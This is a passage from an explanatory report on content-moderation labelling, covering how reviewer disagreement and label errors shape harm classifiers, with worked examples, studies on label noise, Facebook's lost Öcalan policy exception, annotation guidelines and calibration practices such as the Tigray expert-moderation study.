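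OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters and did not report how many referrals led to arrests or charges. It also did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. Without knowing the outcome of each referral, outsiders cannot estimate how many were false alarms. Finding missed threats would require a separate sample of conversations that reviewers flagged but did not refer. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not said which figures it will include.

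One case OpenAI cited in support of its referrals concerns a farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, the investigators had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, who assess a flagged message together with the surrounding conversation. In context, a sentence that looks like a plan might turn out to be an answer to a question or part of a story the chatbot was helping to write, though it could also look worse.

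### Labels on child-abuse reports

American companies normally report child sexual abuse to the CyberTipline, a national reporting system at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which makes the reports available to the police. Anthropic publishes counts of its reports in three categories. The figures below are for January to June 2026.

| Category | Reports | What the category covers |
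|---|---|---|
| Hash match | 12,614 | Files whose digital fingerprints match those of known abuse material |
| Novel material | 2,018 | Previously unconfirmed files that a classifier identified as abuse material |
| Other exploitation | 193 | Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a minor |

About 85 percent of the reports are hash matches. The first two categories record how Anthropic detected a file, while the third records what somebody may be doing to a child. A hash match is strong evidence that a file is a copy of known material, but it does not alone show whether the uploader is also abusing a child. A new image could point to a victim the police have not yet identified, or the classifier could be wrong. The smallest category combines imminent danger with offences that may have happened some time ago.

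These three headings are for public statistics, and the reports themselves may contain much more detail. The headings alone would not be enough for an investigator with a large backlog, who would presumably want to separate urgent reports from the rest. The counts are not evidence that investigators misunderstand the labels or define abuse differently from Anthropic. Researchers could test this by having investigators and the company's reviewers grade the same reports blind, and the test would be more useful if researchers also knew what each investigation had found.

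## How reviewers' decisions change the classifier

When a moderator clears a flagged post, the post stays up, and the decision may also affect which posts the classifier flags in future. Builders can use the share of flags that reviewers confirm to estimate precision, the share of flagged items that really are violations. They can then use such estimates to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an item. They can also add reviewers' decisions to the labels used to train the next version.

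Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and separate software that deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a person. A new model often has low confidence, so review teams make the final decision, and the model becomes more accurate as it learns from thousands of these decisions. Meta says on another page that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. Accuracy here means agreement with the reviewers. An audit score compares a reviewer's decisions with an auditor's, but a precision estimate compares the classifier's decisions with the reviewer's, so a reviewer's misreading counts against the classifier.

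### A thousand flagged posts

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts as harassment, and 600 of them meet the builder's definition. Reviewers confirm 450 of those 600 and 50 of the other 400.

| | Reviewers confirm | Reviewers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the builder's definition | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Does not meet it | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Measured precision is 500 / 1,000, or 50 percent, compared with 60 percent under the builder's own definition. Reviewers disagreed with that definition on 200 posts, but the gap is only 10 points because their 50 extra confirmations offset some of their 150 rejections. If they had confirmed 150 extra posts, measured precision would have been 60 percent despite 300 disagreements.

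Suppose the company wants a precision of at least 60 percent. The classifier already meets this target by the builder's definition, but its measured precision is too low, so the builder raises the threshold. As TSPA explains, moderation models often produce a continuous confidence score. The table divides the flagged posts by score, using invented figures.

| Score | Flagged posts | Meet the builder's definition | Reviewers confirm |
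|---|---|---|---|
| Higher half | 500 | 360 (72%) | 300 (60%) |
| Lower half | 500 | 240 (48%) | 200 (40%) |

A threshold that excludes the lower half brings measured precision to 60 percent, but the classifier then stops flagging 240 posts that break the builder's rule. It had already met the precision target under that rule. The builder can restore those flags by lowering the threshold, since the model has not changed.

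Raising the threshold might not remove the disputed posts. If most of the 150 are insults to politicians, and the policy team's examples taught the classifier to score such insults highly, they will stay above the new threshold while less obvious harassment of private people drops below it. Measured precision would then rise less than the builder expected, which could lead the builder to raise the threshold again.

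Suppose the builder instead retrains the classifier, using the 500 confirmed posts as examples of harassment and the 500 rejected posts as examples of acceptable speech. By the builder's definition, 10 percent of the harassment examples and 30 percent of the acceptable ones have the wrong label. If the new model reproduced the reviewers' decisions perfectly, it would flag only the 500 confirmed posts out of the same 1,000. Reviewers would confirm them all, so measured precision would be 100 percent.

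By the builder's definition, precision would rise from 60 to 90 percent, because the model would also have learned to avoid 350 false alarms. But it would miss 150 of the 600 violations the old model caught. The measured figure would not show this, because the people checking the model would use the same definition it had learned.

The builder could instead keep only the 500 confirmed posts and take examples of acceptable speech from elsewhere. The 150 disputed posts would then be left out of the training data rather than labelled acceptable, and the model might still recognise some similar posts because they resemble other abuse. However, the builder would also lose the 350 useful corrections.

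### Random errors and the boundary

Whether more data would help depends on the kind of error. Suppose first that reviewers share the builder's definition but press the wrong key at random, at a rate *r*. Let *p* be the probability that a post with certain features is harassment. Reviewers will label it harassment if it is and they press the right key, or if it isn't and they press the wrong one:

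*observed probability = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (1 − 2r)p + r*

If *r* is 0.2, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, 0.6 becomes 0.56 and 0.4 becomes 0.44. Every value other than one half moves towards one half without crossing it. Given enough data, a model that flags whatever is more likely than not to be harassment would therefore still flag the same posts. This holds only if *r* is below one half. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it the model would flag the posts that are probably not harassment.

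*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the equivalent result for whole classifiers, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird published in 1988. If a share *r* of the labels is wrong, a classifier with a true error rate of *R* disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of *r + (1 − 2r)R*. When *r* is 0.2, classifiers with true error rates of 5 and 10 percent disagree with 23 and 26 percent of the labels. The better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels, but the gap has narrowed from five points to three, so it takes more data to tell the two apart. In the guarantee Diochnos proves, the number of examples required is proportional to *1/(1 − 2r)²*. This factor is about 2.8 when 20 percent of the labels are wrong, 25 at 40 percent and 100 at 45 percent.

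The result assumes that each error is independent of the others and of the post's content, and that harassing and harmless posts have the same error rate. It also assumes that the model can represent the right rule and that the training method finds the best fit, which can be computationally hard even for simple rules.

The cut-off must also be one half. If a platform deletes posts only when the model is 90 percent confident, random errors matter more. With *r* at 0.2, the observed probability can never exceed 0.8, so a platform whose model estimated it perfectly would never delete anything. The builder would have to lower the cut-off to restore the old behaviour.

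Unequal error rates also move the boundary. In the worked example, reviewers rejected 25 percent of the posts that met the builder's definition of harassment and confirmed 12.5 percent of those that did not meet it. If these errors were random within each group, reviewers would confirm a post with probability *0.625p + 0.125*, where *p* is the probability that it meets the definition. With a cut-off of one half, the model would flag only posts for which *p* is at least 0.6. A builder who knew both error rates could correct this by lowering the cut-off to about 0.44, because the model would still rank the posts in the right order.

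### When reviewers reject a whole kind of case

Suppose instead that the 150 posts are all insults to politicians and that reviewers reject the flag on every such post. The labels are then wrong for only 15 percent of the flagged posts, but for 100 percent of the insults to politicians. The observed probability of a harmful label for that kind of post is zero, regardless of the builder's definition. Ten times as many labels would only move the model's predicted probability of harm for these insults closer to zero.

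The error rate therefore has to be below one half for each kind of post, not just on average. Diochnos describes a model called Massart noise, in which the error rate varies between items but stays below one half for all of them. Most labels for each kind of item are then correct, although learning from them can be harder than with uniform errors.

This creates a tipping point when reviewers are divided. Suppose posts go to reviewers at random and 40 percent of the reviewers exempt politicians. About 60 percent of the labels on these insults will follow the policy, and a model with enough data can learn the policy's rule. If the share of reviewers who exempt politicians rises to 60 percent, the model will learn the exemption instead. A company could cause this change by moving work from one office to another, even if no reviewer changes their mind about what harassment means.

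The builder cannot determine from statistics alone whether most of the labels share a systematic error. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, a 2026 paper on errors in data collected from scientific articles, makes the general point that once a systematic error is in the majority, no purely statistical check can separate it from the truth. Finding the error takes outside knowledge or a record of where each value came from. For harm labels, the outside knowledge could be a set of labels from the policy team, and the record could show the reviewer's office and the version of the guidelines.

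### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) corrupted labels on purpose and tested the resulting models on correct ones, as Reidsma and Carletta did in their simulation. They trained a model to sort messages, such as support requests, into categories, using 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test items, all written by a language model. The model was 86.9 percent accurate when trained with the original labels. The researchers then replaced some labels, either with random wrong ones or always with the category that earlier models most often confused with the correct one, such as password problems for login problems.

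| Labels replaced | Kind of error | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random | −0.2 |
| 20% | Random | −3.4 |
| 40% | Random | −8.7 |
| 20% | Consistent confusion | −7.4 |

Consistent errors in 20 percent of the labels did nearly as much damage as random errors in 40 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain because each result comes from a single training run. The researchers also used the test items to decide which categories to confuse, which may have exaggerated the harm. On the other hand, the experiment was milder than a misreading shared by reviewers, since most examples of each category kept the right label. Label errors also made the model less confident. With 20 percent random errors, its average confidence was 12.3 points below its accuracy, whereas the model trained on the original labels was overconfident. Training may not be the only cause, because the researchers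 also calibrated the model's confidence on corrupted labels.

A systematic error can affect a particular group of cases only if the model can recognise that group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested this with medical images. They took one group, such as women or older people, and relabelled a random 25 percent of its diseased patients as healthy. For each of 11 combinations of dataset and group, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals. Accuracy fell significantly only in datasets where a model could easily identify a patient's group from the image. In the other datasets, the correct labels for other patients mostly compensated for the wrong ones.

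A harassment classifier would similarly need to recognise politicians before it could learn to exempt them. The title in "Councillor Dale is a gutless, lying clown" would help, but without "Councillor" the post might look like an insult aimed at any other person. The model would then treat it like other insults, and the wrong labels would slightly weaken its detection of all insults.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, examined training and threshold changes together. Their model classified about 192,000 breast scans as dense or non-dense, and it could identify the scanner's manufacturer perfectly. For one manufacturer at a time, they relabelled 30 percent of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories as non-dense. They then set the threshold so that the model would classify 10 percent of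 the non-dense scans in a separate sample as dense. They did this once with correct labels in that sample and once with the same kind of error as in the training data. The table shows the share of dense scans from the affected manufacturer that the model detected.

| Affected manufacturer | Share of all scans | No wrong labels | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and threshold setting |
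|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |

When the sample used to set the threshold had wrong labels, dense scans labelled non-dense looked like false alarms, so the threshold had to rise to keep false alarms at 10 percent. The same thing happens when a builder raises a threshold because reviewers have rejected correct flags. Correct labels at the threshold stage prevented nearly all of the damage for Hologic scans, but not for GE or Fujifilm scans, because one threshold applied to every scan and Hologic's scans largely determined it.

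Insults to politicians probably make up a small but recognisable share of abuse, so they may be more like the Fujifilm scans. If so, the policy team could not undo what the model had learned from the reviewers by checking the threshold. The comparison is loose because Stanley and colleagues changed only some of the labels in one category, while reviewers who exempt politicians would change nearly all the labels on those insults.

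The effect of mislabelled items also depends on how close they are to the boundary. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score chatbot replies, with 30 percent of the preferences reversed. Reversing the pairs with the clearest difference in quality left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing the pairs closest in quality nearly destroyed it. Definition mismatches probably also concentrate on borderline items, so an overall error rate may understate their effect. Reversing 10 percent of preferences at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, a drop Wu thought unlikely to trigger an audit.

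Systematic errors can do less harm than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that shifting ratings systematically had almost no effect on a reward model's performance on correct data, while random errors steadily reduced it. This is probably because a uniform shift preserves the order of the replies. Reviewers who grade everything one step too low therefore do little harm to a model that only needs to rank items, but exempting one kind of item changes the ranking.

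None of these experiments involved real moderators, and the researchers chose the errors themselves. The experiments show that a consistent mismatch can change a model in the way the mathematics predicts, but they don't show how often this happens on platforms.

### Posts that nobody reviews

Reviewers can correct the classifier's mistakes only on posts that reach them. If the classifier wrongly flags a post, a reviewer may clear it or the author may appeal, but a post it wrongly misses usually goes unreviewed unless a user reports it.

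A harassment classifier gets a label for a post only if it flags the post. Learning theorists call this kind of problem apple tasting, a framework that dates from work by Helmbold and colleagues in 2000. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) describes a shopper who finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it, and compares this to a company that decides which job applicants to interview and learns little about the rest.

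In the worked example, raising the threshold removed 240 violations from the reviewers' queue. Reviewers no longer see those posts, so their decisions can't show that the threshold is too high. Retraining has a similar effect. Once the classifier has learned to ignore insults to politicians, it sends reviewers hardly any. Even if the vendor later corrects its reviewer training and every reviewer adopts the policy team's definition, they will have few of these posts to apply it to. User reports bring in some of the missing posts, but they depend on who reads a post and who bothers to report it.

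A builder who treats every unflagged post as harmless adds another error. Fraud investigators have the same problem, because a company with no confirmed fraud may be honest, may never have been audited, or may have fooled the auditors. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats such companies as unlabelled and estimates the share of fraud that auditors miss. But it assumes that every fraud is equally likely to be missed, which would be false if auditors consistently overlooked one kind of fraud.

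Late labels cause a related problem, according to *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026). Some accounts that a detector flagged looked like false alarms because they were not yet on the list of confirmed fraud, but the platform later banned many of them. Until then, the detector's measured precision was lower than its true precision, and a model trained on the list would have learned to classify those accounts as innocent.

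Reviewing a sample of unflagged posts can reveal what the classifier misses, but a random sample will contain very few violations. Sampling mainly posts that score just below the threshold will usually find more. But a classifier that has fully learned an exemption may give the exempt posts scores near zero, far below that range. Some of the sample therefore has to come from posts with very low scores, and someone who knows the builder's definition has to label it.

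### What a rejection leaves out

In the worked example, reviewers rejected 500 posts that the model had flagged. The model was wrong about 350 of them under both the builder's definition and the reviewers'. It was right about the other 150 under the builder's definition, but the reviewers either read the rule differently or made a mistake. If all 500 are recorded as "not a violation", an engineer cannot tell which posts show a problem with the model and which should be discussed with the reviewers.

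The policy team could label a random 100 of the rejected posts without seeing the reviewers' answers. It would expect about 30 of them to meet its definition. A random 100 of the confirmed posts would contain about 10 that don't meet it. These checks would show how much of the apparent error comes from the model, but not why the reviewers disagreed.

A short reason from reviewers would help explain their decisions, much as a doctor's reply helps a medical coder. If reviewers had recorded "target is an elected official" on most of the 150 posts, the pattern would be obvious.

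Recording the reasons for labels also makes it easier to find old labels that may need updating after a rule changes. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that stores past cases with their labels and the rationale for each. When the policy changes, moderators retrieve the cases it may affect and update their labels and rationales. Without such a record, a company that finds it has been applying the wrong rule may not be able to tell which decisions were wrong.

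### The exception that Facebook lost

Facebook, now called Meta, had this problem in 2021 in a case about Abdullah Öcalan, a founding member of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that Turkey, the United States and the European Union consider terrorist. He has been in prison on the Turkish island of Imrali since 1999. Facebook listed both Öcalan and the PKK as dangerous and removed posts that supported them. The fullest account is *Öcalan's isolation*, a decision by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews the company's moderation.

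In 2017, partly because of international concern about Öcalan's solitary confinement, Facebook wrote an internal exception that let users discuss the conditions in which people like him were held. The company did not share the exception throughout its policy team, and it failed to transfer it when it moved to a new review system in 2018. The text remained in a training annex, where moderators could hardly find it, and the public rules did not mention it.

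On 25 January 2021, an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan with the words "y'all ready for this conversation". The caption encouraged people to discuss ending his isolation, and suggested hunger strikes, protests, reading groups and memes. It did not call for his release, mention the PKK or endorse violence. An automated system flagged the post, and on 12 February a moderator removed it as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK. Facebook told the user that it could not review the decision because of the pandemic, but a second moderator reviewed it and agreed with the first.

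Both moderators were working from guidance that lacked the exception. Facebook discovered the mistake only after the user appealed to the Oversight Board, which took the case in April. The company found the 2017 text while preparing its explanation, and it restored the post on 23 April. In July, the Board ruled that the removal was wrong even without the exception, because a call to discuss solitary confinement did not amount to support for the PKK. By that reasoning, the moderators had also read "support" too broadly.

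Facebook told the Board that it was "not technically feasible" to determine how many posts it had removed while the exception was missing. It did not collect error rates for individual rules within the policy, or for exceptions that existed only in internal guidance. It had error rates for moderators and automated systems but refused to give them to the Board.

In the second of its 12 recommendations, the Board asked Facebook to check the automated systems that enforced the policy and, where necessary, remove from their training data any errors caused by the missing exception. It also asked Facebook to add new examples that reflected the restored rule.

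Meta agreed to restore the exception and retrain its reviewers, but it declined the recommendation about training data. Its *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Ӧcalan, founder of the PKK* (2021) explains why. Reviewers reach a decision by answering a series of guiding questions, and their answers help train the automated systems. The lost exception was in a set of additional resources with details and examples, not in the questions themselves, so in Meta's view it had produced no training data and its absence had not affected the automated systems.

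This reply does not fully answer the Board's concern, which was about the decisions reviewers made without knowing about the exception. Meta says reviewers' answers determine whether a post stays up and also train the software. A reviewer who knew about the exception would presumably have answered at least one question differently for the Öcalan post. Reviewers who did not know about it could therefore have supplied wrong training labels, even though the exception was never part of the training data.

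There is no public evidence that the classifier changed. Posts about the confinement of listed people may have been too rare to affect it, and the company published no comparison of the system with and without the disputed labels. The automated flag on the Öcalan post does not show whether it changed, because the system could have learned from earlier wrongful removals or simply recognised a listed man's face or name.

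The Oversight Board later ruled on a post that had been removed under the same policy even though it mentioned no listed person or group. In that decision, the Board repeated the recommendation to evaluate the automated systems and noted that Meta had declined it.

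## Documentation, training and discussion as remedies

Facebook had a written exception for discussing Öcalan's imprisonment since 2017, but the moderators who removed the Instagram post in 2021 had little chance of finding it. A written rule helps only if reviewers can find it and understand it the way its writer did. Organisations try to achieve this with fuller label documents, training and discussion of hard cases.

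### What a label document contains

An entry for a harm category should begin with a definition, broken into required elements that a reviewer can check one at a time. It should also list exclusions, which are cases that resemble the harm but do not count. Borderline examples work best in pairs, one on each side of the line, with a reason for each. The entry should also include a rule for which category to record when two apply, a version date so reviewers can tell whether they have the current rule, and the name of an owner they can ask.

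This invented entry would suit the platform in the Councillor Dale example, whose policy writer wants to protect officeholders as well as private people.

| Part | Entry for "harassment" |
|---|---|
| Definition | Abuse that degrades or torments an identifiable person |
| Required elements | (1) The target is a real person whom readers can identify. (2) The post attacks the person, not only something they did. |
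| Irrelevant | Whether the target holds public office; whether the author has posted about them before |
| Exclusions | Harsh criticism of decisions or work; quoting abuse in order to report or condemn it; fictional targets |
| Borderline, applies | "Councillor Dale is a gutless, lying clown." It degrades a named person. |
| Borderline, does not apply | "Councillor Dale lied about the budget and should resign." It accuses him of a specific act. |
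| Priority | If the abuse is about race, religion or another protected characteristic, record "hate speech" first and "harassment" second. |
| If unsure | Request the earlier messages if context is missing. Send questions about the rule to the owner. |
| Version and owner | 2.1, 1 December 2026, harassment policy lead. Version 2.0 did not mention public office. |

Both example posts call the councillor a liar, so a reviewer who compares them can see that the accusation alone does not decide the label. The entry still leaves some posts unclear. "Dale's leadership is gutless" could be an insult to the man or a criticism of his work, and the owner would have to add a ruling once reviewers disagreed about it.

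The entry leaves out the penalty, which can depend on other facts. In one of TSPA's examples, moderators delete a bullying video if the caption promotes the bullying, but allow a hateful video if the caption condemns it. A company that keeps penalties in a separate table can change them without changing what the label means.

Builders can look for gaps in their written label rules before reviewers start work. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) audit codebooks, the documents social scientists use to define labels. They have a language model label a set of texts, find the categories with the most errors, and read five to ten affected texts for each pattern of error. If the written rule is clear, they attribute the error to the model or the existing label, but if the rule is incomplete or contradictory, they rewrite it and test the new version on fresh texts. They also log the old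 and new wording, the reason for the change and its expected effect.

Tai and Li do not rewrite a rule if the rewrite would need a criterion that the concept's definition leaves open. By that standard, the line about public office is a clarification only if the policy writer had already decided to protect politicians. Otherwise it is a new policy, and someone with the authority to make policy should approve it.

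One of Tai and Li's checks replaces the category names with codes such as "L001". If the model then labels items differently, it was relying partly on the names and not just the definitions. A manager could run the same check with new reviewers, who may bring their own idea of what "harassment" means.

### Documentation proposals and what researchers publish

AI researchers have proposed several standard forms of documentation, most of which concern whole datasets. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 to record whose language a dataset contains and who annotated it. Datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues published in 2021, are modelled on the specification sheets that come with electronic components. They cover why somebody made a dataset, how they collected and labelled it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. CrowdWorkSheets, by Mark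 Díaz and colleagues (2022), concentrate on annotation, including who the annotators are and how the dataset's creators chose them and handled their disagreements.

These forms help a later user judge a dataset. For example, an engineer could learn from them that all the annotators lived in one country. They do not replace a label document, because a reviewer could read a complete datasheet without learning whether an insult to a councillor is harassment.

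Researchers still often don't release the instructions they give annotators. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 computational linguistics papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers had released their guidelines for 34.1 percent of the tasks and reported on annotators' training for 18.7 percent, although they gave the number of annotated items for 86 percent. Reporting improved over the period, but there was no substantial jump after a checklist for authors was introduced in 2022.

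The 34.1 percent is approximate, because even human readers often disagreed about whether a paper's guidelines were available. It may also be too high for the field as a whole, since the search favoured papers that emphasise human annotation. Annotators may have had guidelines that a paper did not include.

Harm datasets have the same problem. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, found that only 11 of the works it covered had published their guidelines. Another seven described the process at length, and most of the rest gave only generic definitions with a few examples. Published guidelines can also be thin. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) counted a screenshot of the annotation screen with a task description as available guidelines. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training AI models, cites an analysis in which 77 percent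 of guidelines for human evaluation had at least one recurring weakness, such as an ambiguous definition or a missing edge case.

### What fuller instructions change

Clearer instructions usually raise agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled political texts separately and did not discuss hard cases, so they had only the codebook to guide them. When they clarified a codebook that had been too vague, agreement rose among people and between people and language models.

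Publishing a codebook does not guarantee that others will apply it as its makers did. Tai and Li cite one for sorting statements about European summits into types such as claiming credit and shifting blame. The original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders working from the published codebook reached only about 0.43. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that the original coders had agreed in conversation on some boundaries between categories and never written them down. A vendor's reviewers face much the same problem if they receive a policy team's document without the training and discussion behind it.

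How builders divide up the task also affects agreement between annotators. In a pilot for *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), one group of annotators applied the definition of hate speech in Malta's criminal code and another used a scheme with several levels. The researchers then converted the second group's answers into "hate speech" or "not hate speech". Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.54 with the legal definition and 0.69 with the multi-level scheme.

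That result seems to conflict with *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), which says that complex schemes typically produce lower agreement than a simple yes or no. The conversion probably explains the difference. Annotators can disagree at one level and still reach the same final answer, so agreement on the final answer may be high even when agreement on the details is low. A platform that needs the details, for instance to choose a reason code, should measure agreement on those too.

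Some gains in agreement come from narrowing the task. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) concerns arguments that leave a step unstated. As the researchers refined their guidelines over four sets of texts, agreement (alpha) on a three-way label rose from 0.100 to 0.412. The sharpest rise followed a rule that defined more precisely which topics the unstated step could concern. The annotators were also gaining practice, which may explain part of the improvement.

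Nakamura and colleagues describe the risk of pursuing agreement for its own sake. A rule that counts keywords is easy to apply consistently but usually captures the concept badly. If a platform defined harassment as any post containing a word on a list, its reviewers would agree almost perfectly. But they would also leave up abuse that used other words and remove posts by victims who quoted what they had been called.

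Evidence that fuller instructions improve validity is much weaker. Tai and Li's rewrites reduced the targeted errors on new texts, but Tai and Li counted errors against existing labels, which they acknowledge can be wrong. Cisco's long definition of harassment made language models agree more closely, but that agreement doesn't show that the definition draws the boundary in the right place.

Reviewers given explicit rules can also disagree with the company that wrote them. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators applied Facebook's community standards to Arabic posts that Facebook had censored during the Palestine–Israel conflict. Their agreement with one another was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.522. For 236 of the posts (53 percent), at least seven annotators found no violation. Facebook's moderators also had internal guidelines that the public cannot see. The result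 may reflect those guidelines, mistakes by Facebook or a different reading of the public standards.

### From policy to screen and training

The design of the labelling screen can change the labels moderators choose. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) tested five layouts for labelling tweets as hate speech or offensive language. One showed both categories and "neither" together, while others asked about hate speech and offensive language separately, in different orders. The layout affected the performance of models trained on the labels. A label document should therefore specify the on-screen questions and their order, because two offices that use the same definitions but different screens may produce different data.

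TSPA recommends a policy search inside the review tool so that moderators don't have to remember dozens of policies. It also warns that too much information about an account can overwhelm moderators and reduce accuracy. The search results could show each policy's version date, which might have helped the Facebook moderators who followed outdated posts in their feed.

The usual form of training depends on the size of the change and on who employs the reviewers. In-house moderators may learn from the platform's staff, while vendors' moderators usually learn from the vendor's trainers. For small changes, companies use online lessons or send a message with the material attached. Moderators then take practice tests on mock cases. A message takes little time, but a small edit can have a large effect. Adding "including elected officials" to a harassment policy changes the correct label for insults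 to them, so a test on a few such posts would be worth the extra time.

New reviewers need particular attention. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7 percent of items as stigmatising, while two returning annotators marked 30.0 and 24.7 percent. The newcomer's agreement with each of them (AC1) was only about 0.1. The newcomer was not necessarily wrong, since the other two may have developed a narrow reading together. The team held several rounds of discussion and then revised its guidelines.

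### How calibration works

In a calibration session, reviewers label the same items separately, then discuss where their labels differ. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends that at least two experts label 40 to 50 articles blind. The team then calculates agreement, looks for unclear definitions and may add or merge categories.

*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes hate speech annotators in Myanmar who worked in pairs. Partners labelled the same posts, then discussed their disagreements on a call with a facilitator. Average percent agreement rose from 68.75 to 93 by the fourth round, but this measure is easily inflated when hate speech is rare. Partners may also have learned each other's habits, and two pairs could each reach 93 percent while labelling posts increasingly differently from each other. Changing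 partners between rounds would reduce that risk.

The choice of practice items also limits what calibration can achieve. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 randomly chosen posts, settled 21 by discussion and refined the guidelines. A third annotator decided the other ten. With the refined guidelines, the pair still disagreed on 120 posts that resembled moderated content and 163 that Bluesky had moderated, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats. Those posts were harder, so the counts don't show whether the refinement helped, but they suggest that calibration on ordinary posts leaves many difficult boundaries unsettled.

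Teams often repeat the exercise until agreement is high enough. The three professional annotators for *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), a test of harmful-content detection, needed three rounds. Repetition can create a false sense of progress when the samples are small. Suppose two reviewers would agree on 80 percent of all posts and must reach 85 percent on a sample of 50, which means agreeing on at least 43. They have a 19 percent chance of passing any one round by luck. If they learn nothing between rounds, their chance of passing at least once in three attempts is

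*1 − (1 − 0.19)³ = 0.47*

A final test on a larger set of new posts would catch many of these false passes. The policy team should label the test posts too, because reviewers who calibrate only with each other can all end up with the same misreading.

### Seven experts and the Tigray war

The most detailed evidence on discussion as a remedy comes from *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*, a study of posts about the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, northern Ethiopia. The researchers, led from the Distributed AI Research Institute, worked with seven experts, including journalists, activists and a former content moderator. Over four months, the experts labelled 340 posts from X (formerly Twitter), drawn from a collection of 5.5 million. Their codebook followed X's policies on hateful conduct, violent speech, harassment and related harms.

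Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*, reports that the experts trained for three weeks and reviewed 55 posts a week. They recorded a reason for each disagreement and discussed the disputed posts in meetings. The experts "started out disagreeing 71% of the time", according to the paper as quoted in allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*. After five meetings, the rate was 40 percent.

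Some disagreements arose because one expert knew something the others did not. A post in Amharic read "Clean the cockroaches". The Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches, but an expert who had been in Tigray during its communications blackout did not recognise the reference. An expert in the diaspora, who had been archiving harmful posts, recognised it immediately.

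The experts also disagreed about the word "Woyane". In *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*, Nuredin Ali (2026), one of the researchers, explains that it means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, but other groups may use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a political party. Policies may protect a party less than an ethnic group, so the label depends on whom the writer meant. During the war, the government and its allies often used the Amharic form to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the party. The experts learned of these different uses when they discussed why their labels differed.

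Discussion works well for such cases because people can share what they know, but the experts still struggled to agree on whether a post was dehumanising.

The researchers also compared discussion with majority voting, which many commercial moderation teams use. According to the paper, "51% of the labels reached through majority voting were different" from those reached in meetings. Since a vote and a meeting will normally give the same label when everyone already agrees, the differences must come from disputed posts, where the majority vote poorly predicted what the group would decide after hearing the reasons.

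That does not prove that the decisions made in the meetings were better. There was no independent standard for the right label. There was also no comparison group that kept labelling without meetings, so practice may account for some of the fall from 71 to 40 percent. The experts also often disagreed with the codebook, and some said it omitted new words used to dehumanise particular groups. Where discussion moved a label towards the experts' own view of harm, it may have moved the label away from X's policy. A platform could treat this as an error or as a reason to change the policy.

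Commercial moderators seldom get to make that argument. The researchers interviewed 15 moderators who had worked for a large platform through an outsourcing company. Supervisors expected them to know the policy "by heart", and platform representatives usually had the last word. Votes settled disagreements, and one complaint was that the larger ethnic or gender group always won, whether or not it was right. A quality analyst said that "what policy says" counted, rather than a moderator's own knowledge.

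The researchers recommend holding frequent meetings where moderators can disagree without fear, creating a process for moderators to help write policy, and ending heavy penalties for those whose accuracy falls below the standard twice in a row. Ending these penalties would make discussion more honest because moderators would have less reason to keep unusual interpretations to themselves.

### What the remedies cost

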